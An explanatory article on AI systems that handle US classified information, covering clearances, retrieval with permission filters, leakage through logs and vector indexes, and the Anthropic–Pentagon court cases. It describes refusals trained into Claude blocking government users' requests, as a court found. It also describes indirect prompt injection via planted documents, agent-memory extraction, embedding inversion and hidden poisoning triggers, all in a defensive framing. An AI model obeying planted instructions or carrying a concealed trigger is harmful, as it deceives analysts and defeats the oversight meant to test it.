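# AI systems that hold classified information: access, custody, transfer and removal

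## How states protect secrets, and what an AI system consists of

Classified information is information that a government restricts because its release could harm national security. Since 2024, American defense and intelligence agencies have handled some of it with large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop these models. Other companies, including Palantir and Amazon, often supply the surrounding software and servers.

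Governments have long had detailed rules on who may read a secret, how to mark it and how to destroy it. Officials wrote them for people, papers and storage devices, and they fit AI systems poorly. An AI system can summarize one document for thousands of readers and leave copies in several places. If someone trains the model on the document, parts of the text can also be stored in the numbers that make up the model.

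### Levels, clearances and labels

The basic American scheme comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which grades secrets by the harm their release could do. Information is Top Secret if its release could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Confidential if it could cause damage. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may make the initial classification. If they have significant doubt about the right level, they must choose the lower one.

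Under the order, a person may read a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible (what people ordinarily mean by a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work, a condition known as need-to-know. So a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. An analyst of Korean missiles, for example, does not need to read about an informant in Havana. Companies need clearances too. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's suit against the Pentagon.

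Agencies put some subjects in compartments, and even people with a high clearance can see the information in them only if they are admitted by name. One type of compartment is the special access program. The Obama administration allowed officials to create one where a statute requires it, or where the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal rules for its level would not protect it. It also told them to keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

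A label therefore has two parts, a level *L* and a set of compartments *C*. A person *p* may open a document *d* only if *L(p)* ≥ *L(d)* and *C(d)* ⊆ *C(p)*. This means the person's clearance is at least as high as the document's level, and the person belongs to every compartment the document belongs to. The person must also have a need to know, which no formula can determine. Computer scientists call the general problem multi-level security. The textbook *Security Science (SecSci)* (Pavlovic and Seidel, 2025) covers it together with access control in an early chapter.

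Under the order, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarizes classified information must also carry its markings forward to the new document. When the sources have different markings, security staff apply the high-water mark rule, which gives the new document the highest level among its sources and all of their compartments. If an analyst merges a Secret report from compartment A with a Top Secret report from compartment B, the result is Top Secret in both A and B. A colleague who can read only one of the sources may not be able to read the merged report.

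This rule matters a great deal for AI because most of what a language model does in an office is extract and summarize. Under two smaller provisions, information stays classified even if someone forgot to mark it, and a compilation of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something that no single fact does.

### Networks and permission to run

The Pentagon runs an unclassified network, NIPRNet, which connects to the internet, and separate networks for secrets, with SIPRNet for information up to Secret and JWICS for Top Secret. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Staff can still carry files across an air gap, and a commercial model has to be brought in that way. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency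 hacker quoted in the same article, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently after a transfer to a classified one.

The Pentagon also grades the cloud services it runs software on. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 2 to 5 are for increasingly sensitive unclassified information. Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret, and users reach it over SIPRNet or other approved private circuits. A Level 6 provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government work and keep it separate from the rest of its business, though DISA expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product.

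Officials and companies use "Level 7" for systems above Secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term". DISA's guide leaves these systems to other policies. An early edition apparently had a section on them, since the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, a log of changes to the guide, records its removal "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". The public can therefore read in some detail what a Secret cloud must do, but has no equivalent document for Top Secret.

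A service at the right Impact Level still needs permission to run. DISA's process has two steps. First, assessors examine a particular cloud service and, if it passes, the Pentagon grants a provisional authorization that covers only that service, not the company's other products. Then the military office that wants to use the service has its own official review the configuration, accept the remaining risk and sign an authorization to operate. Software that runs on another provider's servers inherits that provider's security posture, including its faults, and may lose its authorization if that provider does. Language models are often deployed this way, with one company's model inside another's application on a third's cloud.

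An authorization is a judgment about one configuration facing the threats the assessors considered. Pavlovic and Seidel argue that every security claim has a limited lifetime, because it refers to a particular system and particular assumptions about the attacker. This caution is useful for AI systems because the host (the company or agency running the servers and software) may replace the AI model every few months.

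### The parts of an AI system

When an agency installs what people call "the model", it installs a collection of files and the processes that run them, and each part can contain secrets in a different way.

| Part | What it is | How a secret gets in | When the secret leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Someone trains the model on secret text | When every copy of that version is gone |
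| Fine-tuned add-on | A small extra set of numbers that adjusts the weights | Someone trains the add-on on secret text | When every copy of the add-on is gone, unless someone has merged it into the weights |
| System prompt | Standing instructions at the start of every task | The host writes it in | When the host edits the prompt |
| Context | The text the model has in front of it for one task | A user pastes it, or software fetches it | When the session ends and temporary copies go |
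| Conversation log | Saved questions and answers | The host's software records each exchange | When the host deletes the record |
| Vector index | Documents as lists of numbers, for search by meaning | Indexing software processes each document | When someone deletes the entries |
| Agent memory | Notes an agent saves for later tasks | The agent writes them | When someone deletes the notes |
| Tool credentials | Passwords and keys for other systems | An administrator issues them | When they expire or an administrator revokes them |

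Running a model is mostly arithmetic. The software loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips, converts the context into numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights through many layers to produce one fragment of a word. It adds that fragment to the context and repeats. To avoid redoing calculations, it keeps intermediate results in a cache, which is another temporary copy of whatever the user typed. The software only reads the weights, so the weights file stays bit-for-bit identical to the one the agency installed, however many secrets analysts enter.

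Engineers use add-ons because changing all the weights takes a lot of computation. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation, they leave a large table of weights *W* frozen and train two thin tables, *A* and *B*, whose product they add to it: *W′* = *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many. This is useful for security because the information learned in training stays in a separate file, which an administrator can label, lock up or delete, and the original weights remain free of that information.

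Credentials are a different sort of hazard because they contain no documents but give access to many. An agent is a model that acts through tools, and it can access whatever its credentials allow. According to IBTimes UK, which cites an investigation by *WIRED*, a contractor's credentials gave a personal AI coding agent administrative access to a system on NIPRNet. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says the allegations are without merit.

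### Context and weights

Most of the security problems specific to AI systems arise because information trained into a model's weights stays there, whereas information in its context can be deleted.

If an officer pastes a Secret cable about a naval exercise into a chat window and asks for a summary, the cable enters the context. When the session closes, the model has no trace of it, so the next user's questions cannot bring it back. Copies may survive in the log, the cache or an agent's notes. Tracking them all down can be tedious, but each is an ordinary record in a known place, and administrators know how to find and erase it.

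If engineers train the model on the cable, the training software measures how badly the model predicts the text, as an error *E*, and then shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error: *w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. One cable may change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and thousands of other documents change the same weights before and after it. No row in the file corresponds to the cable, so an administrator cannot select and delete it. The model may retain the cable word for word, in outline, or hardly at all, depending partly on how often the text recurs in the training data. The dependable remedy is to discard the trained weights and go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on the cable.

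Training on classified data also makes need-to-know harder to enforce. Each user gets a separate context, so software can check the user's label before adding a document to it, but all users share the weights. Under the high-water mark rule, a model trained on even one Top Secret document in a compartment would belong in that compartment, along with everything it writes. Proposals for training on classified data have to address this first. Secrets can also move from contexts to weights through logs. An agency may be able to erase a logged conversation, but this becomes much harder once the log has been used as training data.

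### Language models on American classified networks

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab whose models officials could use on classified networks. Anthropic says Claude reached those networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers, also through partners' platforms. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are unclassified, and in July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

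That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal offering commercial models to some three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Accounts of military AI often confuse it with the classified systems because of its size. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Google's Gemini was the first model on it and that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026, all at Level 5. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, repeats a report that companies' products on the portal already operated at Levels 6 and 7. That is probably a confusion with the separate agreements for classified networks, since the same article quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, describing higher classification levels as still to come.

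Those agreements date from May 1, 2026, two months after the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems in a dispute over contract terms. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Some of these companies develop models and others mainly supply chips or servers, so the list does not represent eight new models. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still settling contract details, and the Pentagon gave no date for the models' arrival, so the technology was not necessarily running that day.

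In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, were working with two of the newcomers, ChatGPT and Grok. These are spoken estimates from the official in charge of the change, who did not break them down by network or classification level. In November the office that runs GenAI.mil and Maven became the Superintelligence Office, with no change of mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

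### Outside the United States

Allied governments use the same ideas with different grades. Since 2014 Britain has had three (OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET), and nearly all routine government work falls under OFFICIAL. France cut its grades to two in 2021, *Secret* and *Très Secret*. NATO has four, from NATO RESTRICTED up to COSMIC TOP SECRET. Because the grades do not match exactly, the Obama administration's order lets foreign information keep its original marking or take an American one that gives it at least as much protection.

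Some allies are buying AI for this kind of work too. NATO's communications agency announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for the alliance's operational command, and in November 2025 it contracted with Google for an air-gapped cloud to serve a NATO training and analysis center in Poland. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral in January 2026. None of these announcements is equivalent to the Pentagon's list of companies and Impact Levels, and even that list gives little detail about which systems run where.

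## Answering questions from classified documents

A commercial model installed on a classified network has no information about the reports stored there. Because all users share the model's weights, contractors usually leave them unchanged and put the relevant documents in the model's context each time someone asks a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the data-preparation company Unstructured, told German that such a person has "no business reading reports from covert assets on Chinese military technology". The system has to answer her questions about Iraq without giving her access to the China reports, even when one question concerns both.

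### One question, step by step

Before the analyst logs in, software converts the agency's files into plain text and cuts the text into passages, often a few hundred words long. A small model called an embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores each vector with the passage's label and its location in the document store.

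Now suppose the analyst asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf.

1. She logs in. The system confirms her identity and looks up her clearance, her compartments and her current assignments.
2. She types the question, and the embedding model turns it into a vector *q*.
3. The search software rules out the documents she may not read. Among the rest, it finds the passages whose vectors *d* are closest to *q*, usually by cosine similarity, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
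4. The software fetches the text of the best few passages and places it in the model's context, along with her question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them.
5. The model writes an answer, and the host's software adds a label and displays it.
6. The software logs the exchange. In many systems it also deletes the conversation when she finishes.

The citations matter to analysts, who must be able to mark with certainty where information comes from, according to Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's technology chief at the time (Fortune, 2024). Telling a model to answer only from retrieved documents makes it less likely to answer from memory, but its weights still contain whatever it learned from public text. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, therefore overstates the effect of retrieval when it says the AI is not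 allowed to answer from memory. The analyst should open the cited report before she relies on the number.

The high-water mark rule covers everything in the context, including documents the model did not use, so one Top Secret passage among five makes the whole answer Top Secret. NSA's guide *AI Data Security* (2025) similarly recommends giving a system's inputs and outputs the same classification level, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). NSA aims the guide chiefly at the owners of military and national security systems.

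### Filtering before the search and after it

Search software ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the query, regardless of whether the user is allowed to read them. A compartmented report on Chinese destroyers visiting the Gulf might match the Iraq analyst's question better than anything she is allowed to read. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 100 documents from each of three fictional departments (finance, engineering and legal) into one system, then sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage. With a check, none did, and each search took about 19 milliseconds longer.

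Designers can apply the check before the search or after it. If they filter before, the software searches only the documents the user may read. If they filter after, it searches everything and then removes the forbidden documents from the closest matches. Filtering afterward is easier to build, because the search engine doesn't have to handle permissions, but it has serious faults.

Filtering out forbidden passages after a search may leave nothing to show. To compensate, the software fetches more passages than it needs. If the analyst needs 5 and the software fetches 25, she gets a short list whenever more than 20 of them are forbidden. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) sets out the general rule that the list falls short when the forbidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α, where α is the number of passages fetched divided by the number needed. An Iraq analyst searching an index that covers the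 whole world would constantly exceed that share. Arceo and Narsing measured what fraction of the five best permitted passages survived when their system fetched five times as many as it needed. The fraction was 1.000 in an index of 100 passages, 0.100 at 1,000 and 0.002 at 50,000, though the filter leaked nothing at that largest size.

Filtering results after a search can also leak hidden information. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked PostgreSQL, a widely used database, as ordinary users with limited permissions. For some queries, PostgreSQL first finds the matching records and then checks whether the user may see them. The check takes time, so a query that matches a hidden record runs slightly longer than one that matches nothing. An attacker can ask whether any record has a value between 1 and 500,000, time the reply, and keep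 halving the range. About 20 queries are enough to identify a value among a million possibilities. By combining conditions on several columns, Espiritu and Cash rebuilt whole hidden records. In the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, they recovered hidden words from relevance scores, which depend on statistics for the whole collection. They call filtering after the search "fundamentally flawed" where users can write complex queries. An analyst typing into a chat box has fewer opportunities for these attacks than someone with direct database access, but an agent that writes its own database queries could have nearly as many.

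*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a similar leak in an AI agent's memory. One user's results contained only her own notes, but their order depended on where another user's private notes ranked. The developers fixed this by removing the other user's notes before ranking.

The most cautious design gives each subject its own index. In German's example, the Iraq analyst's library contains no China documents, so a faulty filter could not expose one. This design takes more storage, because a document that *m* groups may read has to exist in *m* indexes, as Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separation as strong for the most sensitive material and filtering after the search as insufficient by itself. The duplication seems worthwhile for compartments,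 since officials already keep each one small and separate. Within a compartment, filtering before the search is probably enough, provided the software checks each result again before fetching its text.

### Why the filter sits outside the model

If a designer instead gave the model every document and wrote in the system prompt that it must not discuss China with Iraq analysts, the model would decide what each analyst could see, and a cleverly worded request might change its decision.

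*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate between the model and the document store. The gate checks the user's role and assignments and the document's label against a policy written by an accountable person. It never reads the request, so no wording can widen access. Requiring an assignment as well as a role approximates need-to-know. In the paper's test hospital, for example, a doctor could open her own patients' charts but not those of all other patients. The gate runs before the software fetches any text, and it refuses anything the policy does not expressly permit.

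They also tested whether models could write the document labels for the gate. Seven configurations of six models graded the sensitivity of 78–86% of documents correctly, but in the worst case reproduced the list of permitted readers for only 23%. On 214 cases from court rulings on American health privacy law, the most accurate configuration still allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem. *ARBITER* (2025), a filter that uses a language model to enforce roles, reached 85% accuracy, which its developers considered too low for deployment.

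Models have improved quickly, so these scores may soon be out of date, but the stronger argument does not depend on them. A report on Chinese missiles does not show which analysts an agency has assigned to the subject, so even a perfect reader could not work out the access list from the text. The model has to get that information from a personnel record, which ordinary software can read without error.

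Checking a model's answers before release is a weak substitute for controlling which documents it receives. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 defenses for retrieval systems, tested a filter that deleted any phrase copied from a protected document. The filter eliminated copying of long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. Paraphrases can reveal secrets as well as quotations can, so software should keep forbidden documents out of the context altogether and rely on the model's discretion only in deciding what to share from documents the user may read.

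### Stale permissions and mixed documents

If the filter reads a list of permitted readers stored with each passage in the index, an administrator has to update every Iraq passage to end the access of an analyst who moves from the Iraq desk to the Cuba desk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls stored permissions brittle for this reason. It is safer to store only the document's label in the index and look up the analyst's admissions each time she asks a question. When she moves, only her personnel record has to change, and the index needs updating only when an official changes a document's label.

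Delays can still arise when one system holds the permissions and another holds the vectors. In a small simulation on a single database program, *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) found an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between the two updates. A classified system that received permission changes in a nightly batch would have a gap of hours. This delay is the best argument for checking permissions again after the search. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* explains that a late check can consult the authoritative list, while a filter inside the index relies on a copy that may be out of date. Using both gives complete results and current permissions.

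Saved conversations can also reflect out-of-date permissions. If the analyst reopens a chat from her time on the Iraq desk, it may still contain the passages that the software fetched then. Arceo and Narsing recommend rechecking permissions at every turn of a conversation.

A report that is otherwise Secret may contain a single Top Secret paragraph. The Obama administration's classification order requires authors to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level. Indexing software that ignores these marks has to treat the whole report as Top Secret, so readers with Secret clearances cannot read any of it. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built does this, because it uses one label per document. Software that keeps the marks can split the text at paragraph boundaries and label each passage separately. A passage that spans two paragraphs takes the higher mark.

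*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a finer method, in which software removes names and other details the user has no right to see before the text reaches the model. This would let more people use a mixed document, but the software will sometimes fail to recognize sensitive details. Labels can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues cite one defense that remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted the labels on 5–10% of documents.

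### Hostile instructions in a document

The model receives the system prompt, the analyst's question and the retrieved passages as text in one context, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting a command in a document, such as an instruction to disregard other reports and state that the Gulf is empty.

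*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains why commands planted in retrieved documents are hard to catch. Checks on the user's question miss them because the command is in the document. The attacker can hide the text from human reviewers, and one planted document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because they collect intercepted messages, captured files and foreign websites, and an adversary can plant commands in material it expects an agency to index.

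The permission filter limits the damage a hostile document can do. Instructions hidden in an Iraq document cannot make the system fetch a China report the analyst has no right to see, because the filter checks the analyst's rights whatever the model requests. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 prompt injections and obtained no forbidden documents with the filter on, compared with success rates of 62–80% with it off. However, the user typed the hostile instructions in their test, so it did not measure attacks hidden in documents.

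The filter does not protect against commands planted in documents that the analyst may read. Such a command could make the model leave out a report or give a false number. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that an agent might use its tools without authorization, which on a classified network could mean sending a passage to someone without clearance for it. The risk is greater when the agent has its own broad credentials, so designers should give it only the rights of the person it is working for. Screening documents for suspicious text helps, but Liu and colleagues report that when attackers tailored planted documents to a detector, it missed up to about 96% of them. Agencies should assume that some hostile documents will get through and restrict what an agent can do without a person's approval.

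### What one session leaves behind

Answering the warship question takes a few seconds but can leave classified text in many places. Agencies do not appear to have published retention schedules for their classified AI systems, so the last column below describes how such software normally works.

| Copy | What it contains | Who holds it | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and document store | Vectors, labels and text of the source documents, which exist before the session, and anything the analyst uploads | The host | When administrators delete the entries and rebuild the index |
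| Search cache | Recent questions and results | The host | When it expires |
| Model cache | Numbers computed from the context | The host, in the servers' memory | When new work overwrites it or the server restarts |
| Saved chat | Questions, answers and sometimes the passages | The host, on the analyst's behalf | At the end of the session, or when someone deletes it |
| Audit log | Who asked, which documents came back, and often the full text | The host and the agency's security staff | When the agency's retention period ends |
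| Monitoring records | Samples of questions, passages and answers | The host, and sometimes a software supplier | When the retention period ends |
| Agent memory | Notes the agent made for later tasks | The host | When someone deletes them |
| The analyst's files | The answer, pasted into a report | The analyst and her readers | Under the ordinary rules for classified papers |
| Backups | Any of the above | Storage administrators | When the agency overwrites or destroys them |

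According to German, secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. Some systems may keep them, and deleting the chat does not by itself clear the logs or backups. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses the term "secondary leakage" for cases where text that the system kept from unauthorized users reaches administrators or outside companies through logs, monitoring and caches. Whether a developer's staff can reach these copies depends on who controls the servers.

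After a leak, investigators need to know who saw which documents, so deleting the whole log would not be a good solution. A sensible compromise is to log document numbers instead of the passages themselves, though the analyst's question can be sensitive too. Under the high-water mark rule, few technicians would have the clearance to read a log of everyone's questions.

An agent's memory carries text from old tasks into new ones. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how attackers extract this text by naming a topic to steer the search toward certain records, then telling the model to repeat whatever the search returned. An agent that serves several analysts therefore needs the same permission filter on its memory as on its documents.

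### Recovering text from a vector index

Vectors can sometimes be turned back into the passages they came from, though some organizations have stored them on the assumption that this is impossible. According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), researchers recovered 50–70% of the words in a sentence from its vector in 2020, and in 2023 another team exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) long.

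The 2023 method, vec2text, uses two models. The first guesses the text from the vector. The software then runs the guess through the same embedding model and compares the resulting vector with the stolen one. The second model uses the difference to revise the guess, and the process repeats until the vectors stop getting closer.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied this method to newer commercial embedding models, using texts of 60–80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related questions exactly (ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces) from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, as well as 24.5% of general instructions and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages. Training the attack took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which is within the means of any intelligence service.

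These rates may overstate the danger. Many health questions use stock phrasing, and Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well their models could guess without a vector, so some of the success may come from familiarity with English. Passages in a working index are also much longer than 80 characters, which should make exact recovery harder. But a spy may need only a name and a place. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used the 2023 method without adapting it to their data and recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the locations in 98 Wikipedia biographies. They recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes, which were full of clinical shorthand. Military reports are full of jargon too, so an off-the-shelf attack might do badly against them, but an adversary with similar documents could train a better one.

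Chakraborttii and colleagues took their vectors from records that they had already deleted. Vector databases commonly mark an entry as deleted and hide it from searches but leave it on the disk. Backups keep it too, so the database's delete command is not enough to erase it. An administrator who sees an empty search result may wrongly conclude that the secret is gone.

Keeping the embedding model secret offers only partial protection. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every published attack of this kind needs either access to the embedding model or some matching pairs of texts and vectors. Many agencies probably use commercial models that an attacker can also obtain, and Chakraborttii and colleagues got similar results when they used three other models in place of the victim's. Some designs also scramble the vectors, applying a different secret transformation for each group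 of readers so that one group's searches cannot match another's documents. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) found that this separates the groups well, but that an attacker with a few hundred pairs of original and scrambled vectors can undo the transformation.

The classification order does not mention vector indexes, but its marking rule covers extracts, and an index entry from which an attacker can recover names seems to be an extract. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored vectors the same access controls and retention rules as the source text. In a classified system, each entry should therefore carry its passage's label, and the high-water mark rule should set the label of the whole index. If Iraq and China reports share an index, every administrator who can copy the file needs admission to both compartments, which is another reason to index the reports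 separately.

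## Who controls a model installed on a classified network

A vector index contains the government's secrets, so the agency decides who may copy it. The model weights on the same servers usually belong to a company that wants to keep them secret too. Developers spend enormous sums training a leading model, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without permission and retrain it to remove the refusals the developer put in. The developer has to worry that the agency's administrators will copy the weights, and the agency that the developer's employees will read its documents. The servers may also belong to a third party, such as Palantir or Amazon, whose administrators might be able to do both.

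The government vets the people who handle its secrets. A company's facility clearance does not cover its staff, so each employee who does this work also needs a personal clearance. A developer has no equivalent procedure for vetting an agency's system administrators, so it relies on contracts, the host and encryption.

Someone must also be able to repair or replace the model, notice misuse and switch it off. Most of what the public knows about who holds these powers comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

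### Claude Gov

According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling of August 27, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see users' prompts, alter Claude Gov or shut it down after giving the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Claude's weights cannot be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic had to train a new version and replace the installed model to change its behavior.

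The Pentagon decided whether to install each new version. Before each decision, the Pentagon and cloud providers ran security tests. They also gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responded to feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.

Anthropic guards against misuse of the public version of Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

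The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Judge Lin found that this was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If a Pentagon user had broken the policy, the only technical obstacle would have been any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. The risk scores might have alerted someone in the government, but not Anthropic.

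These findings rest largely on declarations by two Anthropic executives. The government did not rebut them, although its original case depended on their being false. At a hearing in March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude once it was on government systems, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government said then that an audit was under way, but by August it had not claimed that the audit had found anything malicious.

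### OpenAI's cloud deployment

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement gives the developer a much larger role in running its model. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon would not get copies to install on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI would also run its own safety software around the model and keep employees with security clearances involved.

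If a user asked for something the agreement forbids, the monitor on Claude Gov would have recorded a score and passed the request to the model. OpenAI's software could block the request, and a cleared employee could investigate. Because the software is separate from the weights, OpenAI could also adjust it without training a new model.

Cleared staff can see faults in the model that their colleagues outside the network cannot, but they can't easily report them. For example, an engineer who finds that the model misreads a certain kind of intercepted message isn't allowed to show the prompt to the uncleared team training the next version, because the prompt is classified. She has to describe the problem in unclassified terms or invent an unclassified example that causes the same mistake.

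In an internal memo that The Information published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". This is weak evidence, since he was writing about a rival on the day it won the Pentagon's business. However, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account either, because they don't know how often the software blocks a request or whether the Pentagon can overrule it.

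The design, as announced, gives OpenAI more technical access to classified systems than Anthropic had. Claude Gov would have been the safer choice if the Pentagon had been worried only about developers' access.

### What the courts decided

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

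Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that the danger was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behavior into a future version. They said real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

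A developer could poison a model by training it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its context. Testing can find common faults, but it cannot rule out a hidden one like this, because testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to type it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and a laboratory that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them all.

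This is true of every developer's models, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a change Anthropic had made, and it did not dispute that it controlled when a new version was installed. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was the Pentagon's distrust of the company, which Judge Lin traced to Anthropic's public criticism.

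The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the company did not fit the supply chain risk designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines such a risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this definition as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

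A month later, on September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in which Congress wrote "any person" in place of "an adversary". The Act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation in order to disrupt or control its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design when it trained restrictions into it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

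The majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Katsas wrote that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas.

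The two courts hardly disagree about access. Huamani reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had already suggested, at the oral argument in May, setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box".

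The majority was concerned about the next version of the model. A developer shapes each version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one because, as a speaker at the May argument put it, AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today". This is the strongest part of the government's case. An agency that keeps a version it has tested is safe from later tampering, but that version will soon be outdated, so in the long run the agency depends on the developer's choices.

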